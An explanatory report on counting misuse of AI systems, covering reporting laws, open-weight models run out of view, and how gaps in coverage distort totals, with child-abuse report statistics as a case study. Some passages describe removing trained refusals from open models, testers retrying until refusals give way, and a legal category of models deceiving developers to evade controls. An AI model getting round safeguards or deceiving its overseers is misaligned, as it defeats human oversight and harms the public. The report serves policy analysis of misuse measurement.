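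Trained refusals still work inside such a service. If the model declines to write ransomware, the request and the refusal both happen on the operator's own hardware, but the operator knows no more about them than if they had happened on the user's laptop. Privacy law favours this design, because the GDPR requires companies to build data protection into their systems from the start. The design also protects the operator against an order like the one in the New York Times case. Companies that want to reduce their legal risk therefore have good reasons to handle more of their traffic this way, and they can't count the refusals in that traffic unless they decide in advance to add a counter.

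### Legal duties to report and keep logs

US federal law requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Since 2024, the provider has also had to preserve the contents of each report for a year. The law does not require providers to search for such material, so a company that cannot read its users' requests will rarely learn of anything it must report.

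Each year the center publishes the number of reports from each company, so this one kind of harm already has something close to an industry total. That total doesn't measure demand, because a company may report a file that a user uploaded or an image that its model produced, and neither kind of report shows how many requests the model refused.

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to score borrowers, to be able to log events automatically. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The logs are meant to help trace faults and risks in a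 particular system. The Act does not require anyone to add up refused prompts, and a general assistant is not normally a high-risk system, even if a bank employee asks it for ransomware.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to track and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to comply. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the relevant part of the Code, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement set to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

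The deadlines under the Code depend on the harm. After learning of its model's involvement, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or rights. A developer may have to report within two days if a user gets working ransomware from its model and shuts down a power company with it, but has no incident to report if a classifier blocks the same request.

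The Code comes closest to covering blocked requests when it mentions near misses, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A full incident report must include any patterns from monitoring that are reasonably connected to the incident, such as "individual or aggregate data on near misses". The company can leave these out of its first report, but must include them in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If a provider blocked 400 similar requests before a ransomware attack, the EU's AI Office might therefore learn about them, but only after the attack had succeeded. The provider would not have to report the number if no attack followed.

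A company may also have to review its safety framework or update a model's risk report after a near miss, so a company that follows the Code needs some internal way to notice them. But the Code doesn't set a threshold, require a regular total, or say how much of a provider's blocked traffic counts as near misses. A blocked request for ransomware from a capable criminal gang probably counts, but a false alarm does not.

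According to one of the Code's recitals, relevant information may already be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of a serious incident, so companies should track it beforehand. They must then keep the documentation for at least five years. This is in tension with ZDR, but the Code does not forbid ZDR. Companies should report "to the best of their knowledge" and redact whatever other EU law protects, so a provider that deleted the prompts can report that it doesn't have them.

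US state laws on advanced models set an even higher bar. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Almost every type of incident on the law's list involves actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's parameters. The exception is a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. That could include an attempt that a safeguard stopped, but it concerns the model's conduct, not a user's request for malware.

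California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports with combined, anonymised information about these incidents, starting on 1 January 2027. Given the definition, the numbers should be very small. New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the act gives developers 72 hours to report and exempts the reports from the state's public records law. California has a similar exemption. Illinois's law also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

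### A count that three states do require

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, come closest to requiring a demand count. California, Oregon and Washington require chatbot operators to detect users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, refer them to a crisis service, and disclose the number of referrals made in the previous calendar year. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the three laws side by side. Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027, and California's annual reports start on 1 July 2027. A referral is a kind of safeguard activation, because software detects a dangerous conversation and diverts it, although the person at risk is usually the user.

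A legislature can require a count without requiring anyone to store or publish conversations, as these laws do. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* bars operators from including identifiers or personal information in their reports, and the state posts the data online. An operator could comply by adding one to a running total each time its chatbot shows the notice.

The three totals will still be hard to compare. Washington also requires operators to detect eating disorders. Oregon covers intent to self-harm as well as thoughts of it, and expects the chatbot to do more if the user continues after the first referral. The same conversation could therefore add a referral to Washington's total but not to California's. California's reporting section also doesn't specify whether operators should count referrals to users in other states.

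A more basic flaw is that California's reports are allowed to contain "only" the number of referrals and a description of the operator's protocols. Readers would also need the number of users or conversations to calculate a rate, and an operator that wanted to provide that figure would have to publish it elsewhere.

### Monitoring models that run out of sight

A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot see what most people do with the model, yet the EU Code does not excuse the developer from monitoring. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that the Code acknowledges this difficulty and encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate instead on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to people who build on the models. That may describe the practical effect, but the final text makes no such exception. Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate"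 post-release monitoring of every model under the chapter, whether or not people can download it.

The measure lists eleven example methods, most of which work without access to prompts. A developer can collect user feedback, open anonymous reporting channels, provide incident forms, pay people who find flaws, set up community testing and public leaderboards, talk regularly to affected groups, and support outside research. It can also search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use the model, and collect information about breaches of its licence. If someone used a downloaded model to write ransomware, an analyst might recognise the model's style in the malware, or the person might boast about it on a forum.

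Only two of the methods clearly require observing the model in use. One is privacy-preserving logging and analysis of metadata, for which the Code mentions watermarks (hidden patterns that help identify a model's output later). The other is monitoring features that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning, and the Code gives this example only for models whose parameters are not public. A developer that also runs its own open-weight model in a chatbot has to monitor that chatbot. It may have good logs of its own service but none for copies on other people's machines.

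The methods that need no logs can find attempts and failures, but they will almost never find a refusal that worked. People report successful jailbreaks and malware infections on their networks, but they don't report that a model on a private laptop declined to help. So for downloaded models, the Code's list can provide evidence about misuse but not a demand count, even if a developer follows every suggestion on it.

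The duty may also end too early. Under the Code, this monitoring lasts until the developer retires the model from the market. If a company withdraws an open-weight model from its website, the copies that people have already downloaded will still work.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* exempts qualifying free and open-source models from its transparency chapter unless they pose systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Many smaller models that people run at home fall below that threshold, and the Code's monitoring duty does not apply to them. Developers of larger open-weight models must protect the parameters from theft only until publication. A closed model is exempt from the same security rules if a more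 capable open-weight model is already available.

California's law on advanced models has no exemption for open weights either. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. But its 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that never sees how people use its model may not discover one until the news reports it.

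## Open-weight models on hardware no provider can see

Someone who wants ransomware can avoid hosted services by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computer. No company handles the request, so none can record it. But people also run open-weight models on company servers and through hosting businesses. Companies can keep logs in both cases, so only some use of open-weight models is hidden from them.

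### A request on a private computer

The user downloads the model, a very large file of numbers, usually from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. After that the user needs no internet connection. A program loads the file into memory, the user types the ransomware request, and the answer appears on the screen. The developer's computers receive nothing. In *Local AI Governance*, a literature review, Sokhansanj (2025) writes that outsiders cannot monitor such use without hacking into the machine.

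The largest models do not fit on an ordinary computer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, needs several servers in its original form. To get a model that runs on good consumer hardware, engineers can store a large model's numbers less precisely or train a small model on a large one's answers. Both methods lose some quality. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an idea of the loss. In September 2026, the best model that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the leader on a general index of AI ability, while the best open model of any size scored three points below.

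Developers release some safeguards along with an open-weight model. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), separates safeguards built into the model from software that surrounds it. Trained refusal is built in, so the model may reply that it can't help with ransomware. Some developers also publish a content filter, a classifier that runs alongside the model, but the user can switch it off. AISI still considers such filters useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated users, and for companies that build products on the model.

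If the model refuses a request or the filter blocks it, any log stays on the user's machine. AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a newer open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking exercises, and that its testers got past the refusals with a few more tries. AISI could count those refusals only because it ran the tests itself.

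Another safeguard, one of the most durable for an open-weight model, leaves nothing to count even on the user's own machine. A developer can remove material on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, from the training data so that the model learns little about it. AISI and its research partners found that this could be more than ten times as effective as defences added after training at resisting attempts to retrain a model for harm. A model trained this way may try to answer a dangerous question and get it wrong. The model has not refused and no filter has acted, so there is no event to log or include in a demand count.

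Anyone who has a model's parameters can also remove its trained refusals. Complete removal ends the demands, but removal may be incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report on Chinese AI by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees. According to that report, the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu originally refused roughly 95 percent of the time, and an altered version refused between 3 and 6 percent of the time. If a user sent 100 requests of the kind tested to each version, the original would produce about 95 demands and the altered one about five, so even a perfect log on that user's computer would show fewer demands on the more dangerous model.

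### Company servers and hosting businesses

A company that runs an open-weight model on servers it owns or rents can see what its employees and customers type. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If a guest asked this assistant for ransomware and it declined, Airbnb could log the refusal. Alibaba would not normally know about it, so an industry count based only on model developers' figures would miss the refusal even if Airbnb had logged it.

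Hosting companies run open-weight models for other businesses and usually charge by the amount of text processed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day in August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March.

A host can observe its traffic much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. Prompts pass through its machines, and it can add a classifier, ban accounts and keep totals. But if the host offers a model without adding a classifier, the model's trained refusals may be the only safeguard left, and the host could count them only by labelling responses automatically.

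Hosts could report these demands, and so could companies such as Airbnb. Apart from the state rules on companion chatbots, the main AI laws don't require either to publish a total, and it is unclear whether any of them does so voluntarily. Most of the available figures about hosts measure volume, such as tokens processed or requests served. A host that publishes its volume already has the denominator for a demand rate and would need to add only the number of demands.

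Developers could also collect some data before they publish a model. AISI's guide includes staged deployment, in which the developer first offers the model through a service it controls, watches how people use it, and releases the parameters later. Demand counts from the first stage would show what people ask for, but they would probably understate later misuse, since people with criminal plans have good reason to wait until they can download the model.

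In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, describes a variant of open-weight release in which the developer publishes most of the model but keeps some layers on its own server. A downloaded copy could not answer without contacting that server, so the developer could at least count requests. Casper lists security, efficiency and competitiveness as open problems for the approach. Users who choose open models for privacy would also have little reason to want it.

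### How much use goes through open-weight models

Nobody has a count of all requests to open-weight models. The available figures are counts of files, routed requests, reachable servers, developers or selected companies, and each leaves out a different part of the models' use.

Download counts are the easiest measure to obtain. *The ATOM Report* (2026) relies mainly on public data from Hugging Face, which records how often each model is downloaded and which models people have adapted into new ones. The House chairmen used a similar measure when they wrote that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year.

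A download count measures how many times a file was fetched, not how much the model is used. Airbnb could serve its 80,000 daily exchanges from a single download, while an automated test that fetches a fresh copy each time it runs could add hundreds of downloads without anyone typing a prompt. Users can also pass copies to each other, which adds nothing to the count.

Download totals also combine very different models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own study of January to August, reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters accounted for 83 percent of all-time downloads. Such models are tiny by current standards, and few could be much help to someone writing ransomware. No model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded, although the most capable open models date from that year. AI coding agents have also started to generate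 traffic on the site directly, so a rise in downloads need not mean a rise in human users.

Router traffic comes closer to measuring use. A router passes a developer's requests to any of many models, and one such service, OpenRouter, publishes rankings of its traffic. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek overtook Google in those rankings on 3 August 2026, and August was the first month in which an open model led by number of requests. Eight of that month's top ten models by tokens processed had open weights.

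These are real requests, but only those that developers sent through OpenRouter. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude go directly to the provider, and developers who pay for a router may be more likely than most to compare prices, which favours open models. Requests to a model running on a private computer never pass through a router. When Mozilla launched its report, it announced that open models power roughly a third of "real-world AI usage". The usage charts in the September edition cover only routed traffic. If the announced share rests on the same kind of data, it excludes models run on private computers and cannot represent AI use as a whole.

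Researchers can also scan the internet for self-hosted model servers by contacting a very large number of addresses and counting those that reply the way common model-serving software does. This counts only machines that strangers can reach. It normally misses a laptop behind a home router or a bank's server behind a firewall, but it may include a test machine that its owner forgot months ago. Some servers list their installed models, but that list does not show how often anyone uses them. A careful user with something to hide would also be among the least likely to leave a server exposed.

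Surveys can reach people whose servers no scan would find. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla asked developers around the world which models they used. Among those adding AI functions to their applications, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. Of those who used open models, 51 percent ran them in production, meaning in a product or process in regular operation, compared with 63 percent for closed models. If both sets of figures describe the same group, about 40 percent of that group ran an open model in production and about 45 percent ran a closed one, so closed models were more common in production even though more developers used open ones.

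Both percentages count developers rather than requests, so a developer who tried an open model for an afternoon counts as much as one whose product answers millions of questions. The survey covers only people who build applications, which leaves out private users who download a model just to chat with it. It probably also misses most criminal users, who are unlikely to answer questions about their software.

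The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) had better access to individual companies. Over seven months they obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that the chairmen also drew on classified briefings, which outsiders cannot check. The chairmen concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track.

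Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so sales figures would not reveal them as users. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and sells it under its own name. The model's origin became public only after an independent developer recognised it. Before then, a survey asking Cursor's customers whether they used Chinese models could have collected honest but wrong answers.

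DoorDash reported that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a significant way, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each. That definition excludes small experiments, but it treats a family that cost $5,000 the same as one that cost a hundred times as much. The chairmen presented the three companies as illustrations and were mainly concerned about dependence on China, so their report has no estimate of total use. They also recommended an "AI bill of materials", which would help future counts by listing the models inside a product and so showing which companies to ask for figures.

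### Evidence of misuse

Some people publish models with the safeguards removed. In his late 2025 talk, Casper said that searching Hugging Face for two words that commonly label such models returns about 7,000 results. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, also reports thousands of these models, including hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI had delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing. It trained a version to behave maliciously and concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available.

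Casper's figure is a count of search results. It may include several copies of one model in different sizes or formats, and models that don't work as labeled. It leaves out altered models that have other names or were never published. It also doesn't show who uses these models. Some users want help with crime, but others are researchers, novelists or people annoyed by refusals to harmless questions. The figure does show that people who want a model without refusals don't have to alter one themselves, because they can download one of thousands.

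There is stronger evidence that criminals use local models to generate images of child sexual abuse. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find such images online and have them removed. The charity observed that offenders still choose open-source models as their main tool for generating these images because the models run offline on the offenders' own devices, with few, if any, opportunities for anyone to moderate or detect what they do. The lack of records is therefore one reason offenders choose these models. If the same is true of other crimes, a demand count will miss a disproportionate share of deliberate attempts.

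The foundation's observation concerns image generators and does not include the number of attempts behind the images. Any refusals by a local model would leave no trace in the images that investigators find.

Evidence on other crimes is thinner. The House chairmen describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. They cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. That shows serious misuse of an open-weight model, but DeepSeek's models are also available through hosted services. We can't tell from the model's name alone whether the attacker ran it on their own hardware or through a company that could have logged the requests.

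Sokhansanj acknowledges that conclusions about local AI rely on extrapolation, because local misuse is hard to trace and researchers have mostly studied closed models. For example, he cites a report that found incidents involving generative AI in 80 percent of the countries that held elections in 2024. In most cases, the model could not be identified. Investigators can still learn something from such incidents, but they have to work back from the harm to the tool.

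### How far open models trail, and how much it matters

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best public closed ones on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took open models' scores on 3 December 2026 and found when a public closed model had first reached them. This was 93 days earlier for the leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days earlier for the best one from the United States, Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in its own index for the period from January 2026.

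Estimates differ partly because they use different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day each day since. *How far behind are open models* counts each new open model as closing every gap outstanding at its release. On one measure, this puts an earlier Kimi model about ten months behind, although it was closer than that to the leading closed models. All these estimates leave out unreleased closed models, so the gap to the strongest models in existence is probably larger.

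For hacking ability, the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Zhipu's name abroad. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in 2025. It cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that the closed models Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, had shown in April. According to the House chairmen, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

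People who worry less about open models can point to this delay. It gives defenders with access to the best closed models some months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download the same ability, although AISI calls the window short. Models that fit on home hardware are also weaker than those in these comparisons. Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Open models also let hospitals and law firms process confidential files without sending them to anyone.

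Papadatos, also quoted by The Next Web, called Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Lower prices also help attackers. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and roughly $85 with the closed Claude models it tested, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the best of the Claude models.

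The delay also limits what monitoring of closed models can achieve. Anthropic requires text from some models, including Claude Fable 5.1, to be stored for 30 days unless a customer qualifies for an exemption. About nine weeks after Fable 5.1 appeared, anyone with enough hardware could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about the same general score, and store nothing. A general score is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and open models have taken longer to catch up on hacking. Still, if open models keep up this pace, Anthropic's rule will cover any given level of ability for less than a year before people can get it unmonitored.

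In 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as proof of safety. A catastrophe would be hard to miss, so the fact that nobody has seen one is real evidence that none has happened. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary fraud, abuse images and malware, which can be common without anyone tracing them to a model.

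Developers have few ways to respond to misuse once a model's weights are public. A company that discovers a dangerous use of its hosted model can add a classifier the same day, ban the accounts involved, or withdraw the model. AISI notes that the developer of an open-weight model can still stop offering the download, which slows the model's spread, and try to draw users to a safer replacement. If Zhipu learned that criminals were using GLM-5.3 to attack hospitals, it could take down the file but could not disable the criminals' copies or find out how many others had tried the same thing.

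## How missing records distort an industry total

Even if every provider published its demand count, the sum would leave out requests to downloaded models, jailbreaks that no classifier detected, and any traffic that providers excluded because of their contracts. An incomplete total can still show whether misuse is rising, provided the missing share stays about the same. If that share changes, the total can rise or fall even when the amount of misuse stays the same.

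### Attempts multiplied by coverage

Coverage is the share of attempts that enters the count, so by definition:

recorded count = attempts × coverage

In an invented example, people make 2,000 attempts in the first quarter and coverage is 50 percent, so the count is 1,000. In the second quarter, attempts rise to 2,400 while coverage falls to 40 percent, so the count is 960. Misuse has grown by 20 percent, but the published figure has fallen by 4 percent. Attempts changed by a factor of 1.2 and coverage by a factor of 0.8, so the count, which is their product, changed by a factor of 0.96.

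An attempt enters the total only if it goes to a service that reports, a safeguard there detects it, and the provider passes on a record. Coverage, the share of attempts that are counted, is therefore the product of three rates. If 80 percent of attempts go to reporting services, safeguards detect 70 percent of those, and providers report 90 percent of what they detect, coverage is only about 50 percent. If some users then leave for local models and the share going to reporting services drops to 64 percent, coverage falls to about 40 percent, although no provider has changed anything.

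Better safeguards, by contrast, raise the total. A classifier that detects 84 percent of attempts instead of 70 raises the count by a fifth, even if users behave as before. A reader who knows only the total might mistake this improvement for a rise in misuse.

The formula also assumes that each record represents one genuine attempt. False alarms and duplicate records inflate the count, so an analyst has to remove them first. Suppose the 1,000 and 960 records are what remain after that.

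### What a count can say about attempts

Nobody knows the exact coverage of AI safeguards, but an analyst might be able to defend a range. Dividing the recorded count by the highest plausible coverage gives the minimum number of total attempts, and dividing it by the lowest gives the maximum. If providers recorded 960 attempts and coverage was between 30 and 60 percent, there were between 1,600 and 3,200 attempts. The maximum is twice the minimum because 60 is twice 30, and collecting more records doesn't narrow that ratio.

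The same range of coverage puts the first quarter's attempts between about 1,667 and 3,333. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so attempts may have risen or fallen. A rise is certain only if the lowest possible figure for the second quarter exceeds the highest possible figure for the first. If C₁ and C₂ are the two counts, and L and U are the lowest and highest coverage in either quarter, this means C₂/U > C₁/L, or C₂/C₁ > U/L. Similarly, a fall is certain only if C₂/C₁ < L/U. With coverage anywhere between 30 and 60 percent, the count has to more than double, or drop by more than half, before the analyst can be sure whether attempts rose or fell.

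| Coverage in both quarters | Attempts behind 1,000 records | Attempts behind 960 records | Rise in count that proves a rise in attempts | Fall in count that proves a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50% | 2,000 to 2,500 | 1,920 to 2,400 | Over 25% | Over 20% |
| 30 to 60% | 1,667 to 3,333 | 1,600 to 3,200 | Over 100% | Over 50% |
| 10 to 60% | 1,667 to 10,000 | 1,600 to 9,600 | Over 500% | Over 83% |
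| Near 0 to 60% | 1,667 or more | 1,600 or more | None is enough | None is enough |

The bottom row has no upper limit because the estimate is the number of records divided by coverage, which grows without limit as coverage approaches zero. With coverage of 1 percent, 960 records would mean 96,000 attempts, and with 0.1 percent they would mean 960,000. For models on private computers, coverage is zero, so the count would stay at 960 whether local users made ten attempts or ten million. An analyst who is sure that hosted services received between 1,600 and 3,200 attempts can therefore say that there were at least 1,600 worldwide, but cannot give a maximum without a separate estimate of local misuse. That estimate could come from capture-recapture methods, which compare overlapping lists of cases.

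A count of zero is weaker evidence that nothing happened when only a small share of events is recorded. Suppose 100 people ask for help with a biological weapon, and each request independently has a 1 percent chance of being counted. The average count would be one, but there is about a 37 percent chance that the count would be zero.

The table is pessimistic because it lets coverage jump from one end of its range to the other between quarters. An analyst often knows more about how coverage has changed than about its level, and can calculate the growth in attempts by dividing the growth in the count by the growth in coverage. If a provider can show that its coverage has shifted by no more than a tenth in either direction, a rise of more than 10 percent in the count means attempts have risen, and a fall of more than 10 percent means they have fallen. This is true whether coverage is 50 percent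 or 5 percent, so low but steady coverage is better for following a trend than high coverage that drifts. The 4 percent fall in the example is too small to show whether attempts rose or fell, even with this limit on coverage.

### Why the gaps are not random

Missing records can distort a demand rate because the gaps are not random. Users and customers choose services partly for how much those services record. If half of all requests were missing from the records by chance, about half the attempts would be missing too, and the number of attempts per million requests would stay about the same.

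Suppose people send AI services ten million requests in a month, and 2,000 of them are attempts to cause harm, or 200 per million. Half of all requests go to services that record nothing. Because people who plan harm prefer those services, four fifths of the attempts go there. The remaining services receive 400 attempts in five million requests, or 80 per million. Even if they detect and record every attempt, their rate is 60 percent below the true rate for the industry.

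Users who move after a block cause a worse problem, because a safeguard can appear to succeed by driving them to models where their attempts go unrecorded. Imagine 1,000 attempts a month on a hosted model whose safeguards catch and record 800. The provider begins to ban accounts more readily, and users responsible for 300 attempts a month leave. Some of them, who made 100 of those attempts, give up. The rest download an open-weight model without refusals and continue to make 200 attempts a month. The provider now faces 700 attempts and, with the same classifier, catches 560. Its count has fallen by 30 percent, although total attempts have fallen by only 10 percent, to 900. Attempts that no safeguard stops have risen from 200 to 340.

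It is unclear how many blocked users move to another tool. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) observed that offenders prefer offline image generators, but this does not show that they switched because of a refusal elsewhere. Many may have started with a local generator and never tried a hosted one. IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* answers the objection that offenders who meet a barrier will just go elsewhere by arguing that every barrier still stops some material from circulating, but it gives no figure for how many move.

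A provider cannot easily measure this movement from its own records. After a ban, it sees only that the account has gone quiet. The user may have given up, opened another account with the same provider, switched to a competitor or downloaded a model, and only the new account has much chance of appearing in the provider's logs. In the example, the 200 attempts that moved to local models could as easily have been 20 or 300.

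Zero data retention creates a different selection effect, because the banks, hospitals and law firms that choose it are not representative of AI users. An analyst who scales up the count from other customers as if these customers were typical will probably get the total wrong, and won't know whether it is too high or too low.

ZDR can also distort a rate through its denominator. Suppose a provider records 1,000 demands in ten million requests, or 100 per million. A large customer then moves two million harmless requests to ZDR, and the provider leaves ZDR traffic out of both figures. The rate rises 25 percent, to 1,000 in eight million, or 125 per million, even though the number of attempts hasn't changed. If the provider leaves ZDR demands out of the count but includes ZDR requests in the amount of use, the rate will be too low. No rate can be calculated for local models because they have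 no denominator.

### Reports of online child sexual abuse

Most of these distortions already affect counts of child sexual abuse material reports. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives these reports through its CyberTipline, mostly from companies that scan voluntarily. The number of reports therefore depends on how much abuse there is online and on how much of it companies scan for, detect and pass on. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures reflect only the level of reporting, not how common the crimes are.

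The size of the services also affects the total. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of disclosures by 15 technology companies and two non-profit organisations, found that growth in reports largely follows growth in user accounts. A rising total can therefore reflect more people online, with much the same rate of abuse. The study also found that about half of the companies' disclosures were missing or poor, which makes it hard to calculate a rate for each company.

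#### The legal gap of December 2020

On 21 December 2020, the EU's rules on confidential communications began to cover online messaging services, with no explicit exception for companies that scanned messages for abuse. Reports concerning the EU fell by 46 percent in the first three weeks, by 51 percent in the first six, and by 58 percent after 18 weeks, according to NCMEC (2022). NCMEC acknowledged that other factors may affect the data but attributed the decrease to the legal change.

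That explanation is convincing, mainly because reports fell so quickly. It is hard to see why offenders across the EU would nearly halve their activity within three weeks, just as the rules changed. Total reports to the center also rose from 21.8 million in 2020 to 29.4 million in 2021, while those it made available to EU countries fell from 1,046,350 to 555,831.

Outside the EU, reports grew by about 39 percent. Had EU reports grown at the same rate, there would have been about 1.46 million in 2021, but the actual number was 38 percent of that. If abuse and detection otherwise followed the same course in the EU as elsewhere, coverage there fell by more than three fifths. That assumption may not hold exactly, but it would have to be badly wrong to explain a gap of 900,000 reports.

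Some offenders may also have changed their behaviour, for example by moving to a service that had stopped scanning. The EU-wide figure combines this effect with the loss of detection, but monthly reports from each company would help to separate them. Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo had publicly committed to keep scanning. If their reports held steady while other companies' reports collapsed, the drop was due to lost detection. A fall at the companies that still scanned would suggest that offenders had left them or become less active.

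The EU's temporary exemption for voluntary scanning took effect on 2 August 2021, but the decline continued through 2021, according to NCMEC's *Briefly*. The annual figures cannot show how quickly each company resumed scanning or whether reports had begun to recover by December. A legal change can interrupt a series on a known date, but coverage may not return to its old level when lawmakers reverse the change.

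The European Commission had trouble assessing the exemption because companies reported their work inconsistently. LinkedIn disclosed that it processed about 21 million images and 63,000 videos from the EU in 2022, according to EU Monitor. Those figures could serve as a denominator for LinkedIn, but the type and volume of data varied substantially between companies, so nobody could simply add up such figures to get a rate for the whole industry.

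#### Encryption and bundled reports

In 2024 the world total fell 43 percent, from 36.2 million reports to 20.5 million, partly because NCMEC had let large platforms "bundle" related reports, so that one report could cover thousands of people sharing the same viral image (NCMEC, 2025). When NCMEC undid the bundling to compare the two years, it found 29.2 million incidents, the NZ Herald reported. Bundling therefore accounted for 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop. The remaining seven million were incidents that companies had not reported at all.

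Facebook accounted for the largest drop. Its parent company, Meta, had begun introducing end-to-end encryption in December 2023, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The center called this the "likeliest factor" in the decline. Encryption reduces detection but gives offenders no reason to stop, and it may even attract some, so Facebook's count would fall even if offending stayed the same or rose.

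Not all of the seven million came from encryption. In testimony to Congress for the center, Souras (2025) identified three main causes, one of which was that Meta, after conversations with the center, had stopped including a handful of images. A few images can change a total substantially when people share them very often. An AI provider's total could also drop sharply if it stopped counting one popular but harmless jailbreak prompt.

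The world total also hid large differences between countries. Tips relevant under German criminal law rose from 89,336 in 2023 to 106,353 in 2024, according to a Bundestag document. In discussing the effects of encryption, Breyer, a critic of the scanning law, cites a Commission report that found a 30 percent drop for the EU as a whole in the same year. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* shows that referrals about abuse material fell by about 24 percent from the first half of the year to the second, yet they rose in 88 countries and territories and fell in 91. A worldwide AI total could likewise fall because of one large provider while misuse grew in half the countries the total covers.

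#### New duties and one very large reporter

The total recovered slightly in 2025, to 21.3 million, but some categories grew much faster. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323 percent and reports of online enticement by 158 percent. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* links both increases to the REPORT Act, a 2024 US law that required companies to report these crimes for the first time. NCMEC regards the trafficking figures as closer to the true volume. Much of the rise comes from better coverage, so the figures don't show that trafficking itself increased fourfold.

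One company's methods can inflate an industry total. The center received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI in 2025, and more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had found possible abuse material while scanning datasets for training AI models. Those reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. Apart from Amazon's submissions, just over 182,000 reports involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse images. That figure is a better measure of misuse than the total, which is about eight times as large.

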